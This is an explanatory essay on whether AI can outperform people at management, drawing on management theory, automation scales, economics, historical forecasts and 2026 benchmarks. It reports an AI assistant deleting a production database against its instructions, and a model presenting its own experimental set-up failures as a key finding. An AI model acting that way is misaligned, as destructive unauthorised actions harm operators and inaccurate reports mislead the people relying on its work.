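# Will AI Outpace People Across Domains and Become the Better Manager?

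## What would it mean for a machine to manage better than a person?

Management is the work of directing people, money and equipment towards an organisation's goals. Software already does some of this work, such as drawing up shift rotas, routing delivery vans and rating drivers. Companies are also trying out AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as email, software or a bank card to pursue a goal over many steps. For seventy years people have forecast that machines would match human skill and then take charge of traffic, factories and firms. Those forecasts are hard to judge because "manage" covers several kinds of work, and "better" depends on what is measured and who the machine is compared with.

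### The parts of the job

The standard list of a manager's functions goes back to the French engineer Henri Fayol, who wrote in the early twentieth century with large companies in mind. In the version that the textbook publisher Lumen Learning reprints, a manager plans (looks ahead and draws up a course of action), organises (builds the structure of people and equipment), commands (keeps the staff at work), coordinates (fits their separate efforts together) and controls (checks that events follow the rules and orders).

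Fayol also considered managing a separate skill from the trade being managed, and one that matters more at higher ranks. *Henri Fayol* (Holmblad Brunsson, 2009) reports Fayol's guesses at how much each skill matters. For a manager on the technical side of a large enterprise, he gave technical competence a weight of 15 and managerial competence 40. The managerial weight rose to 50 for a government minister and 60 for a head of state. Even though the weights are guesses, the distinction matters because an AI system that beats every engineer at engineering has not yet shown that it can run the engineering department.

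Not everyone accepts Fayol's picture. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, in *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), dismissed it as "folklore", as O'Reilly's *The Business Book* recounts. Mintzberg had watched chief executives at work and found their days full of short, interrupted conversations, with little of the orderly planning that the theory describes. So a usable list needs room for interruptions and for people. On a warehouse shift, somebody has to:

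- set the goals (how many parcels, at what cost, with how many injuries tolerated);
- allocate staff, money and machines among the jobs;
- schedule the work;
- monitor it;
- handle exceptions, such as a broken conveyor or a missing lorry;
- deal with people, which means hiring, reviewing, calming and sometimes dismissing them;
- answer for the result.

These parts of management differ in how easily anyone can check them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to AI systems, sorts tasks by verifiability (how easily one can confirm the result) and reversibility (how far one can undo it), among other traits. A program can check a rota against contracts and legal rest hours in a second, and a manager can discard a bad one before it takes effect. A staff review has no such test, and a dismissal is hard to reverse. Machines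 will probably reach the different parts of management at different times, with scheduling well ahead of dismissals.

Answering for the result differs from the other items on the list because it is less a skill than a legal and social position. Nobody can fine a program or bar it from serving as a director. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people keep their value partly because unchecked work by AI agents can create liability, so somebody has to verify it as a last resort. People also keep a role in defining what the agents should aim for. The same paper calls the human advantage provisional, since AI also keeps improving the tools used to measure and check work.

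### Capability, reliability and authority

Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given task. Reliability is how consistently it does the task in real conditions, including rare and hostile ones. Authority is the decisions an organisation has allowed the system to make, and delegation is giving it that authority, with or without a human check.

In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a service runs on, although its instructions forbade this. The assistant was capable enough to write and run working software, but it was not reliable. It also lacked the authority to delete anything. It could do so because it had access, and a system's access is often broader than its authority.

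Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite that case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and then measure the gap it shows. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, gave tools a 20% chance of failing and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

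Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many struggled when the same request was worded differently. Newer models' stated confidence matched their results more closely, and the newest models broke the rules least often. The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability could differ elsewhere, because the team used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single software set-up.

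A good average can mislead. If an agent succeeds at a task nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is what matters to someone who wants one good draft. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which matters more for a task like payroll that has to be right every week. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, the nine-in-ten agent gets 0.64, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, which seems perverse, though it is useful to know for certain what a system cannot do.

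How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much authority it has. In the Princeton team's judgement, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still "an unacceptable autonomous system".

### Stages and levels of automation

Authority comes in degrees. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale, which has ten levels, for the remote control of undersea vehicles, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at 3 it narrows them down, and at 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always reports to the person, at 8 it reports only if asked, and at 9 it reports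 only when its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important for a busy manager. If the manager is in a meeting and doesn't respond, the machine stops at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. Both levels count as human oversight, which means a person can inspect, veto or stop a machine's decisions.

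A single scale is too coarse for most real systems, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages and let each have its own level, from low to high. Their aim was a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Applied to a warehouse rota, the scheme looks like this:

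| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The manager asks who is free | Software collects absences, orders and traffic data |
| Analysing it | The manager estimates tomorrow's load | Software forecasts the load hour by hour |
| Choosing | The manager writes the rota, perhaps from suggested options | Software picks one rota |
| Acting | The manager tells the staff | Software publishes the rota and books agency workers |

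A warehouse could be near the top of the automation scale for gathering and analysing information, in the middle for choosing what to do, and at the bottom for acting. Neither saying that AI "runs the warehouse" nor denying it would describe this case well. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The manager who used to write rotas now checks them, which needs different habits.

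*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rebuilt the scale for AI agents around the role left to the user. As autonomy increases, the user moves from an operator who directs everything to a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who signs off on risky steps, and finally an observer. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a narrow task. This seems right, and it means that test scores alone can't determine how much authority a system should have.

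*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) likewise treats authority in supply chains as a continuum between people and agents. At the far end is the power to distribute and synchronise work among many actors, which is close to what Fayol meant by coordinating.

### Better by what measure, and than whom?

Suppose a machine and a person each run the same warehouse for a year. The machine might cost less on an average day but far more on its worst day, and one rare disaster can outweigh hundreds of slightly better days. Their costs are also hard to compare. An hour of machine time may cost very little, but somebody has to watch the machine, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence work, the cost of monitoring can make it cheaper to delegate to a person.

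Staff would judge a manager by different measures. A rota with the lowest wage bill may give the same few people every late shift. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. Tomašev and colleagues review research that links it to worse jobs, stress and health risks in ride-hailing and logistics. A firm that counted only deliveries per hour would miss these problems.

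Comparing a machine with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task, and the choice of people can decide the outcome. The fair comparison is the average manager for a small shop that can only hire an ordinary one, and the best manager available for a company choosing who should run its largest plant. In most firms, the realistic alternative to a machine manager is a person who uses the machine, since a firm that can buy the system for one purpose can buy it for the other. A machine could outperform the average manager working alone but do worse than the same manager using its advice.

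An AI that outperforms each person individually may still lose to a team. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, illustrates this with coders who have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers with the reverse. Its model scores a worker or a team by the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is low when either skill is weak. Either specialist alone scores 1.8, while a coder and a writer together average 5 on each skill and score 5. An AI with a skill of 4 in both would score 4, more than either specialist but less than the pair.

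The same model shows why a test taken alone can undervalue a manager. Each worker also has a coordination score, and the most productive size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average of those scores. Specialists score 0.75, which gives a best size of six. Suppose a coordinator joins who has a skill of only 1 in coding and in writing, but a coordination score of 0.97. The average rises to about 0.78, the best size becomes seven, and the firm's output goes from roughly 83 to 91. The coordinator would earn 0.70 alone and earns 2.41 in the firm. If c reached 1, the formula would set no limit on size, and Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI will get there. They think today's models are fairly poor at coordinating, and they see steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Although the model's figures are invented, the same reasoning applies to real tests of a manager, human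 or machine, which have to measure what the team produces.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Even a machine that is better than people at every management task might leave work for them. This argument comes from trade theory, and Econlib, an economics site, traces it to David Ricardo in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draw up 10 schedules or hold 5 staff reviews, and a person can draw up 2 schedules or hold 4 reviews, all of equal quality. The machine has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it does more of either per hour. But the machine gives up two schedules for each review it holds, while the person gives up only half a schedule. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in reviews.

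In an eight-hour day, the firm needs 32 reviews. If the person holds them all, the machine can spend the whole day on schedules and produce 80. If the machine holds them, they take 6.4 hours, which leaves it time for 16 schedules, and the person makes another 16, for a total of 32. The firm therefore gets two and a half times as many schedules when the person holds the reviews, even though the machine is better at them.

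All this depends on machine time being scarce. Once the firm can rent as many machine hours as it likes, it only has to compare prices. A review costs $10 from a machine rented at $50 an hour and $5 from a person paid $20 an hour, so the person keeps the work. The person is cheaper only while their hourly pay is below 80% of the machine's hourly price. A person paid $20 an hour is therefore cheaper only if the machine costs more than $25 an hour. If machine time fell to $1 an hour, the person would have to accept less than 80 cents an hour to compete.

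In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that machine time need not get that cheap, however much computing power the world builds. He reasons that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of the machine's best alternative use keeps rising. In his example, an AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, against $200 for a human doctor, but would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so the human should see the patient.

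Smith is clear that this requires a limit that constrains AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. *Conversation with Noah Smith* raises the objection that if computing power is so valuable, firms will invest in making more of it. The response is that this depends on the technology, which leaves the matter open.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, which is the 80% rule above applied to all work. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but that does not have to mean poverty, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be a higher wage. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

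The condition about scarce resources matters a great deal because people also need land, energy and food. Smith gives the example of horses, which still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when motor vehicles arrived. Their numbers collapsed because the land for their stables and the human time they took were worth more elsewhere. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people could still have a comparative advantage in staff reviews but be unable to live on the pay. Smith expects governments to step in before that happens, but comparative advantage does not guarantee that they will.

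The argument can also fail at ordinary prices. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out that when AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last one, and that giving a middle step back to a person breaks the chain and adds a checkpoint. In the $50 case, the human reviewer saves the firm $5 a review. If briefing the reviewer and feeding the result back into the system costs more than $5, the firm does better to let the machine do the review too. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people already use AI: it is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

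## What did earlier forecasters expect, and were they right?

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, used comparative advantage to forecast how people and machines would share the work of a company in 1985. He thought machines would be able to do every job in the firm but people would keep many of those jobs. Other forecasters of the time also expected computers to progress from payroll work to management, and several gave dates, all of which passed long ago.

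### The forecasts of 1955 to 1960

*Automatic Management*, a 1955 paper in *Management Science*, extrapolated from the technical developments of the day to forecast that scientific research would make management "increasingly automatic". The forecast is hard to prove wrong because "increasingly" gives a direction but no speed.

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made riskier predictions in "Management in the 1980s" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1958). According to Cranswick's *Management in the 2040s* (2016), they reasoned that top managers want to control information and companies want to cut costs, and that computers would help with both. They therefore expected large companies to centralise again, with new specialists taking over planning and top managers doing more of the creative work. Some middle-management jobs would lose status while others rose into the top group, and the line between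 top and middle would become harder to cross. Cranswick points out that they offered no empirical evidence for any of this.

A year later the research institute RAND published *What have computers to do with management?* (1959). It described automation spreading through clerical work, quantitative decisions, routine engineering design, and problems that require discovery. Once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

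### Simon's argument

Simon (1960) made the fullest case in *The New Science of Management Decision*. He divided decisions into programmed ones, which are routine enough for a set procedure, and non-programmed ones, which are new or unclear enough to need judgement. Most decisions fall between these extremes. Klahr and Leavitt give three examples in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in 1966. Preparing a payroll has fixed steps and a fixed deadline. Scheduling a factory's production also recurs, but the result is a plan and the work takes more coordination. Deciding whether to expand the factory has few precedents, and the managers may never know whether they have solved the problem.

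Computers could already do much of the programmed work, but it was harder to show that they could do the rest. In a 1957 talk written with the computer scientist Allen Newell and quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon conceded that most executive decisions, including the most important ones, were poorly structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. But people manage such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer, and Simon and Newell had found that programs could use heuristics too. One program proved mathematical theorems, another learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a third designed small electric motors from customers' specifications. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples.

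Herbert Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Simon would have been surprised if machines took more than a decade to match the brain at solving problems, but he expected eyes, hands and legs to be much harder to replace.

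Simon argued that comparative advantage would determine which jobs went to machines, so a machine would not necessarily get a job just because it could do it. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equal quality in both, he wrote, computers will make the investments and executives will handle the grievances.

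According to Langlois, Simon also expected people to handle irregularities that the machines could not, maintain the machines, design products and organisations, and provide personal services. Simon added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". There would still be bosses, but they would spend less time supervising and more time planning for the unusual.

Simon's best-known sentence, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", belongs to the same argument. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the whole passage, and Simon's next sentence describes the work in which people would keep their advantage. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the claim to 1965. The confusion probably comes from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which, according to *Expert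 Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, covers the same subjects as the 1960 texts. If the twenty years run from 1960, the deadline was 1980.

### What came true

Routine work was automated early, much as the forecasters expected. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts that many of the largest American firms began to automate their most routine administration in the late 1950s. According to Klahr and Leavitt, computers also began to take over stock control and production scheduling from about 1955, including some work that people had done by judgement.

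By the mid-1960s the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had gone further, linking its more than 100 sales offices to a central computer by teletype. When an office sent an order, the computer found the goods in the warehouse nearest the customer, calculated the tax, printed the invoice, updated the stock record and reordered when supplies ran low. On average it began sending instructions to the warehouse less than three seconds after receiving a complete order. Klahr and Leavitt describe the system as replacing several classes of clerks, along with inventory controllers and supervisors.

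*Information Systems in Management Science*, from the late 1960s, describes firms that used computers for payroll, billing and even sausage blending, but whose managers strongly resisted using them in management. At about the same time, *Will Management Be Automated By 1975* answered yes for systems planning and mathematical methods, but no for business judgement and entrepreneurship, in 1975 "or ever".

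| Forecast | Date | Order of events | Effect on managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Management* (1955) | Sets a direction, not a speed | Not specific enough to score | Right for routine decisions |
| Leavitt and Whisler (1958) | About a decade early, on Cranswick's reading | Clerks felt the change well before middle managers | Plausible but unproven |
| *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) | Sets a condition, not a year | Right that clerical work would come early | Right that cost would matter, but feasibility mattered for decades longer |
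| Simon (1960) | Wrong: 1980 and 1985 both passed | Right about routine work, wrong that general problem-solving would follow within a decade | Right that people would keep the unusual work, but largely because machines could not do it |
| *Will Management Be Automated By 1975* (late 1960s) | Right about 1975 | Right that methods would come before judgement | "Or ever" is still open |

Simon judged the forecasts more favorably. In a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, he said that all of them had come true except the 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years, which was off by only a factor of four. His factor of four was right, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. The rest of his claim is hard to accept, because nobody in 1994 could have staffed a company entirely with machines.

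### Did middle management shrink?

In Cranswick's summary, Leavitt and Whisler predicted that some jobs would sink and others would rise, though they are often remembered for predicting the end of the middle manager. At the time, large companies were hiring middle managers to keep track of growing operations. In 1966, eight years after the forecast, Leavitt and David Klahr reported that computers had changed many routine jobs but had hardly touched top managers. The effect on jobs between these levels was unclear, but middle line managers "have not been swept away". Leavitt and Klahr also fairly pointed out that the forecast was for 1986, still twenty years away.

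Cranswick, an IT adviser, thinks the forecast came close to describing the companies of about 1990, with influence concentrated at the top and middle management reorganised. But he gives computers only part of the credit. He thinks the 1981 peak in American ten-year bond yields also helped to remove middle managers, just as business computing was spreading. This is informed opinion, as Cranswick offers no headcounts.

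There is also a reason to expect the opposite result. Langlois quotes the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, who argued in 1988 that middle management itself grew out of an earlier round of rationalisation. Companies moved the parts of executive work that were easiest to systematise into new, lower-level jobs but kept the executives, which added a layer to the firm. If computers make more of the work systematic, they could create jobs in the same way, at least until software can do those jobs too.

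The prediction that computers would shrink middle management remains unproven. A good test would compare the number of managers per hundred employees, at each layer, in firms that adopted computers early and firms that adopted them late. The total number of managers isn't enough, because it could fall due to interest rates or stay steady even if managers' work changed completely. Similarly, when a company today announces that it is removing management layers because of AI, we learn that the posts are going, but the work may have passed to software or the remaining managers, or may no longer be done.

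The wider fear of mass unemployment did not come true in the period Simon's critics were writing about. A 1966 letter in The New York Review of Books defending *The Shape of Automation* agreed that farms and factories had shed workers, but argued that, on balance, workers had not been pushed out of the labour market.

### Why the machines were late

Poorly structured problems turned out to be much harder than the early programs suggested. Klahr and Leavitt recognized part of the reason in 1966, when they observed that senior managers often find it harder to identify a problem than to solve it. Programs of the time worked toward one goal and detected only what they had been set to detect. A workshop scheduling program might handle all the "rational" requirements of the job but miss the apparently irrational things that a good foreman attends to.

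Much of what the foreman knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but cannot state as rules. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write the rules down. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who observed that a person recognising a pattern often classifies it on a basis "unknown even to himself". Langlois gives the example of making a midnight snack, which is easy for a person because a lifetime of background knowledge lets them ignore nearly all the irrelevant possibilities. Henry Mintzberg, the critic of Fayol, also began to question Simon's account of intuition in his 1977 review of the 1960 book, *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*.

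The optimists also seem to have underestimated how much computing power they needed. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

Meanwhile, computers created new work. Langlois observes that when automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, the phone companies needed skilled technicians and later programmers. Haigh describes a similar change in offices, where specialists in office procedures merged with the computer department and promoted the computer as an information system central to management. Nobody managed to build an all-encompassing system of this kind in the 1960s, but companies still needed people to design and connect systems.

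Simon had already explained how automation could advance without flexible machines. An organisation can build a machine that adapts to its surroundings, or it can simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois compares the first to explorers crossing America on foot and the second to railway companies laying track. Banks could standardise cash withdrawals, so cash machines replaced some tellers. Restaurants tried to standardise service with the automat, where customers served themselves from machines, but it failed to displace waiters. Standardisation probably explains the pattern of early success better than any advance in machine thinking, since payroll and stock control were the easiest office tasks to standardise.

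Simon's argument also leaves out reliability, which matters for management today. When he compared investment decisions with grievances, he held the quality of the decisions constant and looked only at speed. The Princeton tests of AI agents showed that reliability can lag well behind capability.

### Wrong, or early?

This record can be read as evidence that long-range AI forecasts are unreliable and that a new one deserves little weight. The forecasts of the mathematician I. J. Good, which Muehlhauser collected, support that reading. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown from sixteen years to twenty-four.

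But the best-known forecasts are a poor sample of what experts believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty, until after 2022. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish their views. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the more careful forecasters, expected in 1963 that computers would eventually handle a large fraction of low-level decisions, but thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off.

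The optimists may instead have been right but early. RealClearHistory suggests that Simon's mistake may have been "only a matter of timing". The chess result fits that description, as does the 1957 prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem, which also came true decades late. Some sceptics, meanwhile, underestimated AI. Makridakis (1989), in *Management in the 21st Century*, named problem-solving, learning and creativity as the critical skills for the new century, and AI has since made large advances in all three.

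Calling a forecast "early" can excuse it no matter how late the predicted event is. That defense is more convincing if the event happens for the reasons the forecaster gave, and Simon's record on this is mixed. He expected researchers to work out people's heuristics and program them into computers. Most current AI instead learns from data, which avoids the problem of tacit knowledge because nobody has to state the rules. So Simon's reasons for thinking machines could do this work have held up better than his reasons for expecting it soon.

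If his twenty-year forecast for "any work that a man can do" took four times as long as predicted, as the chess forecast did, it would come true in 2040. A single chess match is a weak basis for that date, which is what an employer most needs to know. A company that trusted these forecasts in 1960 would have benefited from computerising its stock records, but if it had also stopped training managers, it would have run short of them long before a machine could take over.

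## Where has AI passed people, and how far will it go?

By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades and had outscored doctors on simulated cases, but it still fell short of the standard one small research group sets for its own staff. How quickly someone can check the result explains more of this pattern than the difficulty of the work, which explains little. This matters for management because much of a manager's work is slow to check.

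### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers, which the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering such questions and having new ideas. But in September OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds more open problems.

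The human baseline is unusually strong here, since every mathematician who tried an open problem failed to solve it. The results don't show whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving, a choice closer to what the head of a mathematics department does.

### Software

The best-known measure of AI's skill at software is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon reflects how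 hard the work is for people, and the agent often finishes several times faster than they do.

An AI agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could use such an agent safely if they knew in advance which tasks were in each group, but usually nobody knows that.

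Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks left to test it on.

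METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow tenfold each year and reach a working year of 50 weeks in about 20 months.

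*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

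Equal multiples of task length are not always equally hard for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard. This is a reason to discount some of the early growth, but all of the growth in 2026 came above that range.

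The larger problem is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the company. Results from inside AI companies are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is a few hours at most, no more than a tenth of a working week.

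The gap looks even wider at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the METR-style horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR side from a general index of AI capability, so the multiples are rough, but the direction is consistent with METR's warning about messy work.

### Diagnosis and forecasting

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, which is closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right up to 85.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for the physicians, who had no reference materials.

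That is a weak human baseline, because a doctor with a very hard case would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Microsoft said that work on everyday cases remained to be done. The comparison also didn't test MAI-DxO in a hospital. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. MAI-DxO is a very different kind of system, but it also needs to be tested in hospitals.

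Forecasting is closer to what managers do. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots on the same questions. The professionals clearly won the early rounds, but those bots ran on models that are now well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to today's AI.

### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work, giving them 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye judged the output by the standards for employees (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

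Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the result does not put AI 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who trusted that report could have made a bad decision because of a set-up error.

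Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November rerun, including those two newer ones, met the standard. That standard is what Epoch expects of its staff, not a score they earned on the same tasks. Some employees' first drafts presumably fall short too, so the gap between AI and a typical employee may be smaller than it looks.

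Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ethan Mollick (2026) is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He grants that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. It also leaves out much of a manager's work.

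### Why checkable work came first

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well for code because a program can run the tests in seconds, reset everything and let the model try again. It also works well for mathematics when a computer can check the answer or the proof.

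Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A manager's results make a poor training signal by comparison. Suppose a better way of running a shop raises its yearly profit by 2%, while luck (the weather, roadworks, a rival closing down) typically moves profit by 10% in either direction. If a company tries the old and new methods for n shop-years each, the standard error of the difference is 10% × √(2/n). For the 2% gain to be twice the standard error, the company needs 200 shop-years under each method, whereas a coding agent could probably attempt the same bug 200 times in an afternoon.

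Even a clear result would not show which of the year's decisions caused it. The staff might have worked harder because of a new bonus or because a popular supervisor came back from leave, and nobody can rerun the year with a different rota to compare. Simulated businesses partly solve this, because an agent can run the same simulated shop thousands of times, but the value of what it learns depends on how realistically the simulated customers and staff behave.

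Forecasters also wait months for results, but their questions eventually have clear answers, and thousands of past questions are available for practice. Forecasters rarely affect the events they predict, whereas a manager who predicts that a worker will quit can offer a pay rise. If the worker then stays, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

Open-ended skills may be improving too. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Some skills learned on checkable work evidently carry over to open-ended work. It is still unclear how much carries over to management, and fast progress in coding isn't enough to tell us.

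### When might AI pass people at everything?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

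When the question was about occupations, the answer changed to 2116. This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were also about what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks, or they may give later dates when they picture a surgeon or a shop assistant. A 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

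Todd reports that in a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution 21 months later. Since researchers' forecast for mathematics was so late, their forecast for "every task" could be too late as well, though mathematics is one of the fields where quick checking of answers has helped AI most.

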